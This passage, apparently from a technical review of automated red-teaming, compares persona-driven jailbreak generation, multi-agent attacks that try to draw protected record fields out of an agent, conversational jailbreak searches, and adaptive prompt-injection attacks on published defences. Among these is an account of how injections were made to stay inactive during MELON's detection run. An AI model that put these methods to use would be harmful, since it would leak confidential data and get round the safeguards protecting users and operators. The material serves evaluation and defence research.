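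In the 2025 test, GPT-4o was the attacker model, the target and the judge, and each version wrote about 2,000 prompts. A follow-up from May 2026, *PersonaTeaming*, reports results for the same versions on six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o. In the table, success is the share of prompts that worked, and diversity is one minus the word overlap between prompts.

| Version | GPT-4o success | GPT-4o diversity | Six-model success | Six-model diversity |
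|---|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 11% | 0.61 | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| With political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | 21.0% | 0.55 |
| With historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 | 25.7% | 0.58 |
| With stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14.3% | 0.57 |
| With yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13.3% | 0.63 |
| With generated experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22.3% | 0.63 |
| With generated ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 | 16.0% | 0.67 |

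The historical revisionist persona raised attack success the most, probably because it set requests in the past. RainbowPlus already includes historical scenarios among its attack styles, and its own successful prompts contained many words about history, so the persona seems to have made heavier use of a known attack class. Generated expert personas did nearly as well on average without lowering diversity. Ordinary-user personas increased diversity in most cases but raised success little, and on the six models the two fixed ones did slightly worse than RainbowPlus alone.

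The gains in variety are smaller by *PersonaTeaming*'s other measure, which compares successful prompts with similar failed ones. The six-model average rose from 0.92 for RainbowPlus to 0.94 with generated experts (about 1%) and 0.98 with generated ordinary users (about 6%), while word diversity rose 7% and 13%. The personas may have changed the attacks' wording more than their mechanism.

*PersonaTeaming* suggests that stated motives make attacks more successful, while details of everyday life make them more varied. The design can't establish this, because the instructions for generating the two kinds of persona also differed. One called for experts who would be particularly effective at writing harmful versions of the prompt, and the other for ordinary users who would write interesting ones. A fairer test would use the same instruction for both kinds of persona, then add or remove the motive.

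Personas were also less effective without RainbowPlus's grid of categories and styles. When the grid was removed, the success rate across the six models fell from 22.3% to 19.0% for generated experts and from 16.0% to 14.2% for generated ordinary users. On Qwen2.5 72B, the ordinary users' prompts barely differed from the starting prompts.

Deng and colleagues caution that the personas can be stereotypes and don't reproduce what real people with those backgrounds would try. In the follow-up, 11 practitioners wrote their own personas, and all were surprised by some of the resulting prompts. They were more reluctant to push towards harmful content when they wrote as themselves than when they invented a character, so the choice of persona may affect which risks human testers are willing to explore.

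### SwarmLeak

In X-Teaming and PersonaTeaming, the target faces only one attacker at a time. *SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, 2026) puts several attackers in a group chat with the target. It cites a Microsoft Research case in which one attacker used three identities to back up the same story and got an agent to reveal private information.

The test has 24 invented workplace scenarios in healthcare, law, finance and software engineering. The target is an agent with access to a confidential record, such as a patient's. Its instructions let it consult the record but forbid it to post any of five protected fields in the chat. The attackers pose as colleagues and try to get it to post them. A program checks the target's messages for the protected values, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

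In one condition, a single attacker talks to the target. In the other, four attackers with different identities talk to the target and also share a private chat, while an overseer picks who goes next but gives no advice. In both conditions, a run ends at the first leak or when it has used its budget of 200,000 tokens. The budget covers everything the attackers and the overseer read and write, including the private chat, but not the target's computation.

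GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, played every attacker and the overseer. In November 2026, Farajidizaji and colleagues reported one run for each combination of scenario, strategy and condition. They used seven strategies, which gave 168 runs per condition on each of five target models. The table shows the share of runs with any leak, the average share of protected fields leaked, and the share of runs in which the target looked up protected data.

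| Target model | Any leak: one attacker | Any leak: swarm | Fields leaked: one attacker | Fields leaked: swarm | Data looked up: one attacker | Data looked up: swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 99.4% | 98.2% | 85.4% | 68.1% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.8% | 95.2% | 91.9% | 74.2% | 100% | 96.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.9% | 44.6% | 37.7% | 24.6% | 95.2% | 79.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 64.3% | 46.4% |
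| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% | 10.1% |

The swarm didn't have a higher leak rate on any model. The largest gap was on GPT-OSS 120B, where the single attacker got a leak in 99 runs and the swarm in 75. The choice of target mattered far more, since the single attacker's leak rate ranged from 0% to 99.4%.

On Nemotron and Qwen, the single attacker and the group of attackers both nearly always got a leak, but the single attacker got more of the record. The rule for ending a run may have contributed. If four attackers ask for different fields, the run ends when the target answers the first of them, before the others can get the rest.

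### Which strategies worked for the swarm

Each run used one of seven strategies, and all four members of a swarm followed the same one. GPT-OSS 120B is the most useful model for comparing the strategies because its leak rate was not close to 0% or 100%. The table shows how many of 24 runs leaked at least one field.

| Strategy | Reason given for sharing the data | One attacker | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
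| Urgency | A blocked task needs it quickly | 12 | 12 |
| Routine handoff | It belongs in a normal handover | 15 | 6 |
| Verification | It would complete a check | 12 | 8 |
| Reciprocity | The attacker offers to share first | 14 | 14 |
| Task dependency | The task needs it as an input | 11 | 12 |
| Steered recommendation | It seems the natural next step | 20 | 11 |
| Consistency trap | The target's earlier advice seems to require it | 15 | 12 |

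Steered recommendation was the best strategy for a single attacker, but reciprocity was best for the swarm. Routine handoff tied for second when a single attacker used it and came last when the swarm did. Coordination may therefore change which strategies work best, though 24 runs are too few to establish a ranking.

Across all five models, the swarm had a higher leak rate in only two cases, task dependency on GPT-OSS and routine handoff on Nemotron, and the difference in each was one run in 24. With reciprocity, the swarm also extracted slightly more of the record from GPT-OSS (38.3% compared with 35.0%). None of these differences is large enough to show that coordination helped.

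The swarm also never succeeded with a strategy that failed for the single attacker on the same model, so a developer who tested only with single attackers would have found every combination of model and strategy that leaked. In one case, only the single attacker succeeded: GLM 5.2 leaked one field to it when it used steered recommendation.

### Why the swarm may have done worse

Coordination uses much of the token budget. When the public conversation is 4,000 tokens long, a single attacker reads it once before writing a message. A swarm reads it at least twice, once for the overseer and once for the next attacker, and both also read the private discussion. At that length, the swarm can send fewer than half as many messages for the same number of tokens. GPT-OSS and GLM looked up protected data at lower rates, which fits this explanation, since fewer requests would give them fewer reasons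 to look it up.

The single attacker may also have had more authority. In half the scenarios, it was the target's team leader, while the swarm consisted of that leader and three ordinary colleagues.

Farajidizaji and colleagues note that their result applies to one swarm design. The attackers couldn't invent emergencies or claim authority they didn't have, which may have made backing up each other's story less useful. The models also ran without extended reasoning. A swarm whose members used different strategies might do better.

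### Agents, attempts, instructions and feedback

These studies don't show that several agents are better than one, because other differences could explain the gains. The simplest is the number of attempts. Guo and colleagues ran X-Teaming on four models from 2024 and 2025, and its average success rate rose from 44.9% with one attempt to 69.6% with three and 78.9% with five. The four roles stayed the same, so the 34-point gain came from the extra attempts.

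If every request were equally easy and the attempts were independent, a 44.9% chance per attempt would give about 95% after five. X-Teaming's lower figure suggests that most of its plans fail on some requests, however different their personas look. DialTree, a single trained attacker, reached 99.5% with five attempts. X-Teaming cost about $80 per target model for five attempts, while DialTree had no charges for outside attacker models. But DialTree required reinforcement learning beforehand, so the comparison shows that a single attacker can succeed more often, but not that it costs less overall.

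X-Teaming's optimiser provides evidence that better feedback helps, since adding one rewrite raised success by 22 points with the same limit on messages to the target. However, PAIR already has one attacker model revise its own prompts after seeing a score, so revision may not need a separate agent. Farajidizaji and colleagues mention a comparison of X-Teaming and ActorAttack at equal token budgets, but the two also use different strategies, so even that comparison can't isolate the effect of dividing the work into roles.

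PersonaTeaming provides evidence that varied instructions help, since the same model did better with expert personas than without them. But a list of different instructions isn't always necessary. Zhang and colleagues found that repeated runs of Crescendo, which uses a single strategy, eventually matched X-Teaming, which uses a list of plans.

SwarmLeak controls best for computation, but it simultaneously changes the number of identities, the private discussion and the number of messages the compute budget allows. Its result can help a developer decide how to use a fixed budget, but it doesn't show whether four colleagues are more persuasive than one when they send the same number of messages.

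Sharing findings may also help only in small groups or with large token budgets. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), a physics study, compared isolated pairs of AI agents with larger groups that shared results. For the same number of tokens, groups of five did at least as well as the isolated pairs. Groups of 18 and 48 did worse, and reached their best results only after using several times as many tokens. Searching for a material's properties is very different from persuading a model, so this result is only a reason to test several group sizes in red teaming.

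An experiment could separate these effects by comparing four conditions: one attacker with one account, one attacker with four accounts, four attackers who can't talk privately, and four who can. Every condition would use the same strategies and send the target the same number of messages. Comparing the first two would show the effect of extra identities, and comparing the last two the effect of coordination. A second round, with the same token budget for every condition, would show whether either effect justifies the extra tokens it uses.

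## Comparing searches on equal terms

A reader can't rank two searches by comparing success rates from different papers, as ActorAttack's widely varying results on GPT-4o showed. A fair comparison has to keep six things the same.

| What to keep the same | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Target | One search attacks the bare model and another attacks it behind a provider's filters |
| Goals | One set has more requests that the target readily answers |
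| Judge | One judge counts a partial answer as a success and another doesn't |
| Budget | One search makes more attempts, or leaves out the queries it used for training |
| Attacker model | The same method does better because a stronger model writes the attacks |
| Tuning effort | Researchers tune their own method and run the others with default settings |

The result can also depend on whether the budget is measured in calls or tokens. In January 2026, *OpenRT* recorded how many of each its attacks used against GPT-5.2. AutoDAN made about eight times as many calls as Crescendo (9,406 compared with 1,161) but used slightly fewer tokens (5.1 million compared with 6.1 million).

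Tuning effort is harder to equalise because it is hard to count. *OpenRT* gave all its attacks the same requests, judge and helper model, yet AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on only 0.5% of requests to DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model, while a set of ready-made jailbreak templates succeeded on 99%. AutoDAN-Turbo did far better in its developers' tests on other models, so the low rate may reflect its setup more than its search ability.

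### The same budget and the same judges

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied most of these controls to five conversational attacks: Crescendo, X-Teaming, ActorBreaker (the later name for ActorAttack), Chain of Attack (CoA) and Foot-in-the-Door (FITD). CoA plans its messages in advance and retries or backtracks when the replies stop moving towards the goal. FITD asks for a little more each time and inserts an easier step after a refusal. All five attacks used Qwen2.5 32B as the attacker model and the same 159 HarmBench requests.

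Zhang and colleagues ran each attack with two budgets. The large budget followed the attack's published design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The small budget allowed 10 exchanges, one plan and no restarts. They also counted successes in two ways, once using the attack's usual judge and once counting only cases where three judges agreed. The table shows the success rates on GPT-4o.

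| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo ranks fourth in the first column and first in the last column. The smaller budget hurt attacks that rely on restarting or backtracking the most. On GPT-5, X-Teaming fell from 56.6% to 31.8% and CoA from 81.1% to 45.9%, while Crescendo barely changed.

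Requiring the three judges to agree made the most difference to FITD, whose success rate also fell from 71.1% to 12.0% on GPT-5. This requirement can only lower a success rate, and it does so most for an attack whose own judge is lenient. Crescendo and X-Teaming already used the strictest of the three judges, which scores on a five-point scale. On FITD's attacks, FITD's own judge counted more than twice as many successes as CoA's judge did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge written for one attack may overfit to it. All three judges were GPT-4o with different instructions, so requiring them to agree doesn't remove mistakes that GPT-4o makes regardless of its instructions.

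With both controls, Crescendo led on three of the four targets and X-Teaming led on GPT-5. But how the two methods rank depends on which budget the comparison uses. The next table includes only successes on which all three judges agreed.

| Target model | Crescendo, 50 exchanges | X-Teaming, 50 exchanges | Crescendo, 10 exchanges | X-Teaming, 10 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 64.8% | 72.6% | 67.3% | 59.8% |
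| GPT-5 (2025) | 19.0% | 37.7% | 18.3% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 64.8% | 79.3% | 63.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 52.8% | 59.5% | 45.9% | 39.0% |

X-Teaming leads on all four models with 50 exchanges. Its list of plans is useful when the budget is large enough to try several of them, but Crescendo is the better choice for a quick test. Testing at a single budget would not have shown this difference, so a comparison should report success at several budgets.

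Some of these gaps are also small. On GPT-4o, with its own judge, Crescendo did about five points better with the small budget than with the large one. Extra exchanges shouldn't make an attack worse, so this difference is probably chance. Crescendo's leads with ten exchanges are not much larger, at 4 to 8 points. FITD's fall of 69 points is far too large to be chance.

### Which part of an attack does the work

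Zhang and colleagues then swapped parts between the attacks, with GPT-4o as the target and a limit of 20 exchanges. They started with Crescendo and replaced the part that writes the messages with the equivalent part from each of the other attacks. They kept the best version, then did the same with the part that revises failed messages, and then with the part that decides whether to continue, retry or stop.

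The choice of message writer made the largest difference, and Crescendo's worked best. Changing the other two parts brought moderate gains. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after reading the previous reply. The other three attacks plan their messages in advance, which may explain why their writers did worse. But planning in advance isn't always a handicap, since SEMA's trained attacker planned its messages in advance and beat Crescendo.

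This experiment tests simplified versions of the parts. To make them interchangeable, Zhang and colleagues limited X-Teaming's writer to its first plan and replaced CoA's backtracking with retries. They also changed one part at a time from a single starting point, so they could have missed pairs of parts that work well only together.

As expected from the findings, combining Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's revision and control produced a better attack. The combination, CrescendoX, had the highest success rate on 19 of 21 models. On GPT-5 it succeeded on 38.7% of requests, 6 percentage points more than X-Teaming. Crescendo alone did better on Claude Sonnet 4.5, by about 6 points, and on Claude Haiku 4.5, by about 3.

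Another experiment tested whether an attack needs an explicit list of strategies. Both versions used X-Teaming's revision and control, and each made 15 runs, skipping requests that had already succeeded. The X-Teaming version used a different plan from its list for each run, while the Crescendo version used the same strategy every time and relied on random word choice to vary the conversation. The Crescendo version had most of its successes in the first few runs. The X-Teaming version improved more slowly but ended at about the same level of success.

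Repeated sampling can therefore break about as many requests as a list of strategies. The test counted only broken requests, not kinds of attack, so the two versions may have found different weaknesses.

### Four kinds of attacker against published defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences using gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers. The defences included special prompts, extra training, filters that detect attacks, and methods that rely on a test kept secret from the attacker.

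| Attacker | Design | Defences attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | GCG | RPO, an optimised defensive prompt | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacker model gets five tries per session, seeing each reply and score, and GRPO updates it after 32 sessions | RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel | 98% on RPO, 100% on Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and every case bypassed on Data Sentinel |
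| Evolutionary search | Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites attacks from a MAP-Elites archive sorted by length and diversity | Eight defences against prompt injection | 71% to 99%, on Gemini 2.5 Pro or Meta-SecAlign 70B |
| People | Over 500 participants compete for $20,000 in prizes | Defences against prompt injection | At least one success on every challenge |

The four families can't be ranked from these results because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. That is a sensible way to test defences, but not to compare attacks. RPO was the only defence they tested against both the gradient and the reinforcement learning attack, and the two success rates differed by two points.

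Attack success also depended heavily on the target model. Spotlighting, a defence that marks which text the model should trust, let through 99% of the evolutionary attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 47% on GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard, a filter, worked best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the search succeeded in 71% of scenarios.

The search also succeeded more often when it had details of the defence. MELON, another of the defences, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls, MELON concludes that an injection caused them. Without these details, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B. When Nasr and colleagues supplied them, the search soon produced injections that stay inactive during the summary run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

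The choice of evolutionary algorithm seemed to matter less. Nasr and colleagues also tried a simpler one that keeps all candidates in a single pool. The archive did better in a few settings, but they don't believe the choice has a large effect on success. They measured success at the attacker's task and not the variety of attacks, so an archive could still be useful for finding different kinds.

### What people found that the search missed

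People and the evolutionary search attempted 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 20 of them (69%) within 800 queries.

Nasr and colleagues don't classify the attacks in those nine scenarios, so it's unclear whether people used kinds of attack that the search couldn't write or just had more chances. Up to about 500 people tried each scenario independently, whereas the search had one run. Its results varied a lot from run to run, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so several fresh starts might have been more useful than one long run.

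Comparing the search with individuals gives a closer result. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and the search beat the other two people. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked.

The share of human submissions that succeed is an even worse basis for comparison. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the filter PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably comes from who took part in each challenge and how often they submitted. Many submissions came from inexperienced people or people resubmitting the same thing.

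### Searching compared with training

In June 2026, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compared three searches with three trained attackers on AgentDojo. Genetic Search is an evolutionary search based on Nasr and colleagues' design. Strategy rewrites a small population of attack strategies. The paper also introduces RETA, a defence that trains an agent to check whether each action follows from the user's task. The table shows success rates on Qwen3-4B.

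| Attack | Type | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | RETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic Search | Search | 57.5% | 25.0% | 7.5% |
| Strategy | Search | 32.5% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| TAP | Search | 25.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| AutoInject | Trained | 35.0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| PISmith | Trained | 25.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| RL-Hammer | Trained | 17.5% | 5.0% | 0% |

The full comparison covers two target models, each tested with no defence and with each of eight defences, for a total of 18 combinations. Genetic Search did best in 17 and tied for first in the other.

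However, the terms weren't equal. Genetic Search had 200 queries per case, while PISmith and RL-Hammer had 80. Each trained attacker also started afresh on every case, and 80 queries in groups of 16 allow only five rounds of training. AutoInject had 260 queries, but its attacker model had only 1.5 billion parameters. Genetic Search's lead over AutoInject on the undefended model was 23 successes to 14, out of 40 cases.

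*PISmith* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for its own method, which trains one attacker and uses it on many cases. Training against the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign took 15,000 queries. Writing ten attacks for each of 1,700 test cases took another 17,000. TAP needed no training but averaged 48.3 queries per case, or about 82,000 in all, and succeeded substantially less often.

The number of cases decides which approach is cheaper. For *n* cases, PISmith needs 15,000 + 10*n* queries and TAP needs 48.3*n*. The totals are equal at

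*n* = 15,000 / (48.3 − 10) ≈ 392.

With 40 cases, as in the June comparison, PISmith trained this way would need 15,400 queries and TAP about 1,900. Searching therefore suits a developer who wants to test a few scenarios, while one who tests thousands may save queries by training an attacker first.

*Learning to Inject* (2026), the paper that introduced AutoInject, isolates the effect of training more carefully. It compares the trained attacker with a random search that uses the same scoring and changes 30% of the tokens in the best suffix so far. The paper tested four rates of change for the random search before making the comparison. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the trained attacker succeeded in 58.0% of cases and the random search in 34.0%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the trained attacker succeeded in 12.6% and the random search in 7.6%.

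AutoInject beat a search that changes tokens at random, but lost to Genetic Search, in which a language model rewrites the attacks. Both results can be right because Genetic Search is much stronger than the random search, so whether training beats search depends on which search it is compared with.

### Why measures of variety disagree

Researchers measure the variety of attacks by text distance, embedding distance, the number of grid cells with a working attack, or the number of distinct mechanisms. The example of the bookshop's assistant shows how these measures can give different results for the same pair of prompts.

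| Two successful prompts | Text distance | Embedding distance | Grid cell | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector role play, and the same role play in new words | Large | Small | Same | Same |
| The inspector role play about the culprit, and the same text about the motive | Small | Small | Different | Same |
| The inspector role play about the culprit, and a fake order from the publisher to name the culprit | Large | Possibly small, since the subject is the same | Different | Different |

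A program that rewards text distance will favour the first pair, which gives a developer nothing new to fix, and one that rewards coverage will accept the second. Only the last measure reliably separates the third pair from the other two, but it requires someone to decide what counts as a mechanism.

Averaging the distances between attacks can also make a search that finds fewer tricks look more varied. Suppose one search finds ten attacks that use two tricks, five attacks for each. The distance is 0 between attacks that use the same trick and 1 between attacks that use different ones. Of the 45 pairs, 25 combine different tricks, so the average distance is 25/45, or 0.56. A second search finds ten attacks, each using a different trick, and every pair is 0.5 apart, so its average is only 0.50.

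*OpenRT* uses an average of this kind, the mean embedding distance between successful prompts. The table shows some of these averages for GPT-5.2, along with the share of requests on which each attack succeeded. In EvoSynth, several agents evolve code that produces attacks. Mousetrap hides the request in nested logic, SeqAR is a genetic algorithm, and HADES attacks through images.

| Attack | Diversity | Success |
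|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | 0.820 | 99.0% |
| X-Teaming | 0.795 | 75.5% |
| PAIR | 0.787 | 38.5% |
| Crescendo | 0.766 | 32.5% |
| HADES | 0.604 | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 0.599 | 2.0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.528 | 11.0% |
| Mousetrap | 0.174 | 97.5% |
| SeqAR | 0.087 | 25.0% |
| Rainbow Teaming | Below 0.001 | 0.5% |

Diversity and success rate are only weakly related overall, so a developer can't use one to estimate the other. The two attacks with the highest diversity also succeed often, but Mousetrap succeeds almost every time with very similar prompts, while AutoDAN's prompts are much more varied and nearly always fail.

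The scores also don't measure how many strategies each attack uses. They compare prompts written for different harmful requests, so an attack that writes new text about each subject will score well even if it always uses the same strategy. Crescendo, for example, scores 0.766 with a single strategy.

Some of the scores don't fit their definition, either. HADES scored 0.604 on GPT-5.2 even though it had no successful prompts to compare. The success rates come in steps of 0.5%, which suggests that there were 200 requests and that Rainbow Teaming succeeded on only one. One prompt can't form a pair, so Rainbow Teaming's score near zero may reflect its lack of successes and not a lack of variety, unless *OpenRT* included failed prompts as well.

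### Measuring mechanisms directly

RETA's developers tried to measure mechanisms without a fixed list of categories. The training of their attacker works as follows.

1. A language model names the strategy behind each injection and explains how it makes the malicious task look like something the agent should do.
2. The program finds 32 components that recur in these explanations, using dictionary learning, a method that describes each item as a mix of a few shared parts.
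3. For a new injection, it picks the components that best match the explanation. A judge then rates from 1 to 5 how fully they account for the injection.
4. The attacker's reward for variety is 1 − (rating − 1)/4. An injection rated 5 earns nothing and one rated 2 earns 0.75.
5. Every 50 steps, the program adds successful injections with ratings of 1 or 2 to its collection and recalculates the components, so a new strategy soon stops counting as new.

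*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* tested the reward's effect by checking injections against a fixed set of known strategies. Without the reward, the known strategies explained more of the attacker's injections as training went on, and the average score (from 0 to 1) rose from 0.797 to 0.860. With the reward, the score fell from 0.777 to 0.659.

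The benefit to defenders is less certain. The paper trained new defenders on the injections from each phase, then attacked them with a kind of injection left out of the training. In the last phase, 25% of those attacks succeeded without the reward and 20% with it. The run with the reward improved much more over time, but only because its first defender was far weaker. The count of strategies also depends on a language model's ability to recognise them, and the program may count one strategy twice if the model describes it in two ways.

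### Why an empty category isn't a safe one

If an archive has no working attack in a cell, the search failed there, possibly because it made too few attempts. Rainbow Teaming, for example, runs 2,000 rounds over 100 cells, an average of 20 attempts per cell. If each attempt had an independent 14% chance of success, all 20 would still fail about 5% of the time. A cell with 20 failed attempts could therefore have a weakness that an attacker would find 78% of the time in ten tries.

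More attempts won't help if the search can't produce the kind of attack that works on the model. On GPT-5.2, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 0.5% of *OpenRT*'s requests and EvoSynth on 99%, with the same judge and the same helper model. A developer who ran only Rainbow Teaming would have seen no successful attacks in almost every category. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 73.5% of requests to Gemini 3 Pro, so a search that works on one model may not work on another.

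A cell can also be empty because of an error elsewhere in the program. The attacker model may have refused to write that kind of attack, the judge may have missed a harmful reply, or a classifier may have put a working attack in the wrong cell. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing can never prove a defence robust, only fail to break it. Likewise, an empty cell in an archive does not prove that the target model resists that category of attack, though it is stronger evidence when the search was strong and had a large budget.

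### What a report should disclose

A reader can weigh a success rate, or an empty category, only if the report includes the following details.

- **Target:** the model version and date, its system prompt and tools, and any filters around it.
- **Goals:** where they came from, and the success rate for each kind of harm as well as the average.
- **Judge:** its model and instructions, whether it also guided the search, and how often it disagreed with people on a sample of replies.
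- **Budget:** queries and tokens per goal, including those for training, tuning and building a library, with success rates at several budgets.
- **Attacker:** its model, how often it refused, and everything it received at the start. Feffer and colleagues found that even the wording of the instructions can change the results.
- **Comparisons:** how much tuning each method received, and whether the older methods came close to their published results.
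- **Variety:** how the report measures it, on how many successful prompts, and whether different requests could account for the score.
- **Categories:** the number of valid attempts in each one, including those with no success, and who or what assigned the labels.
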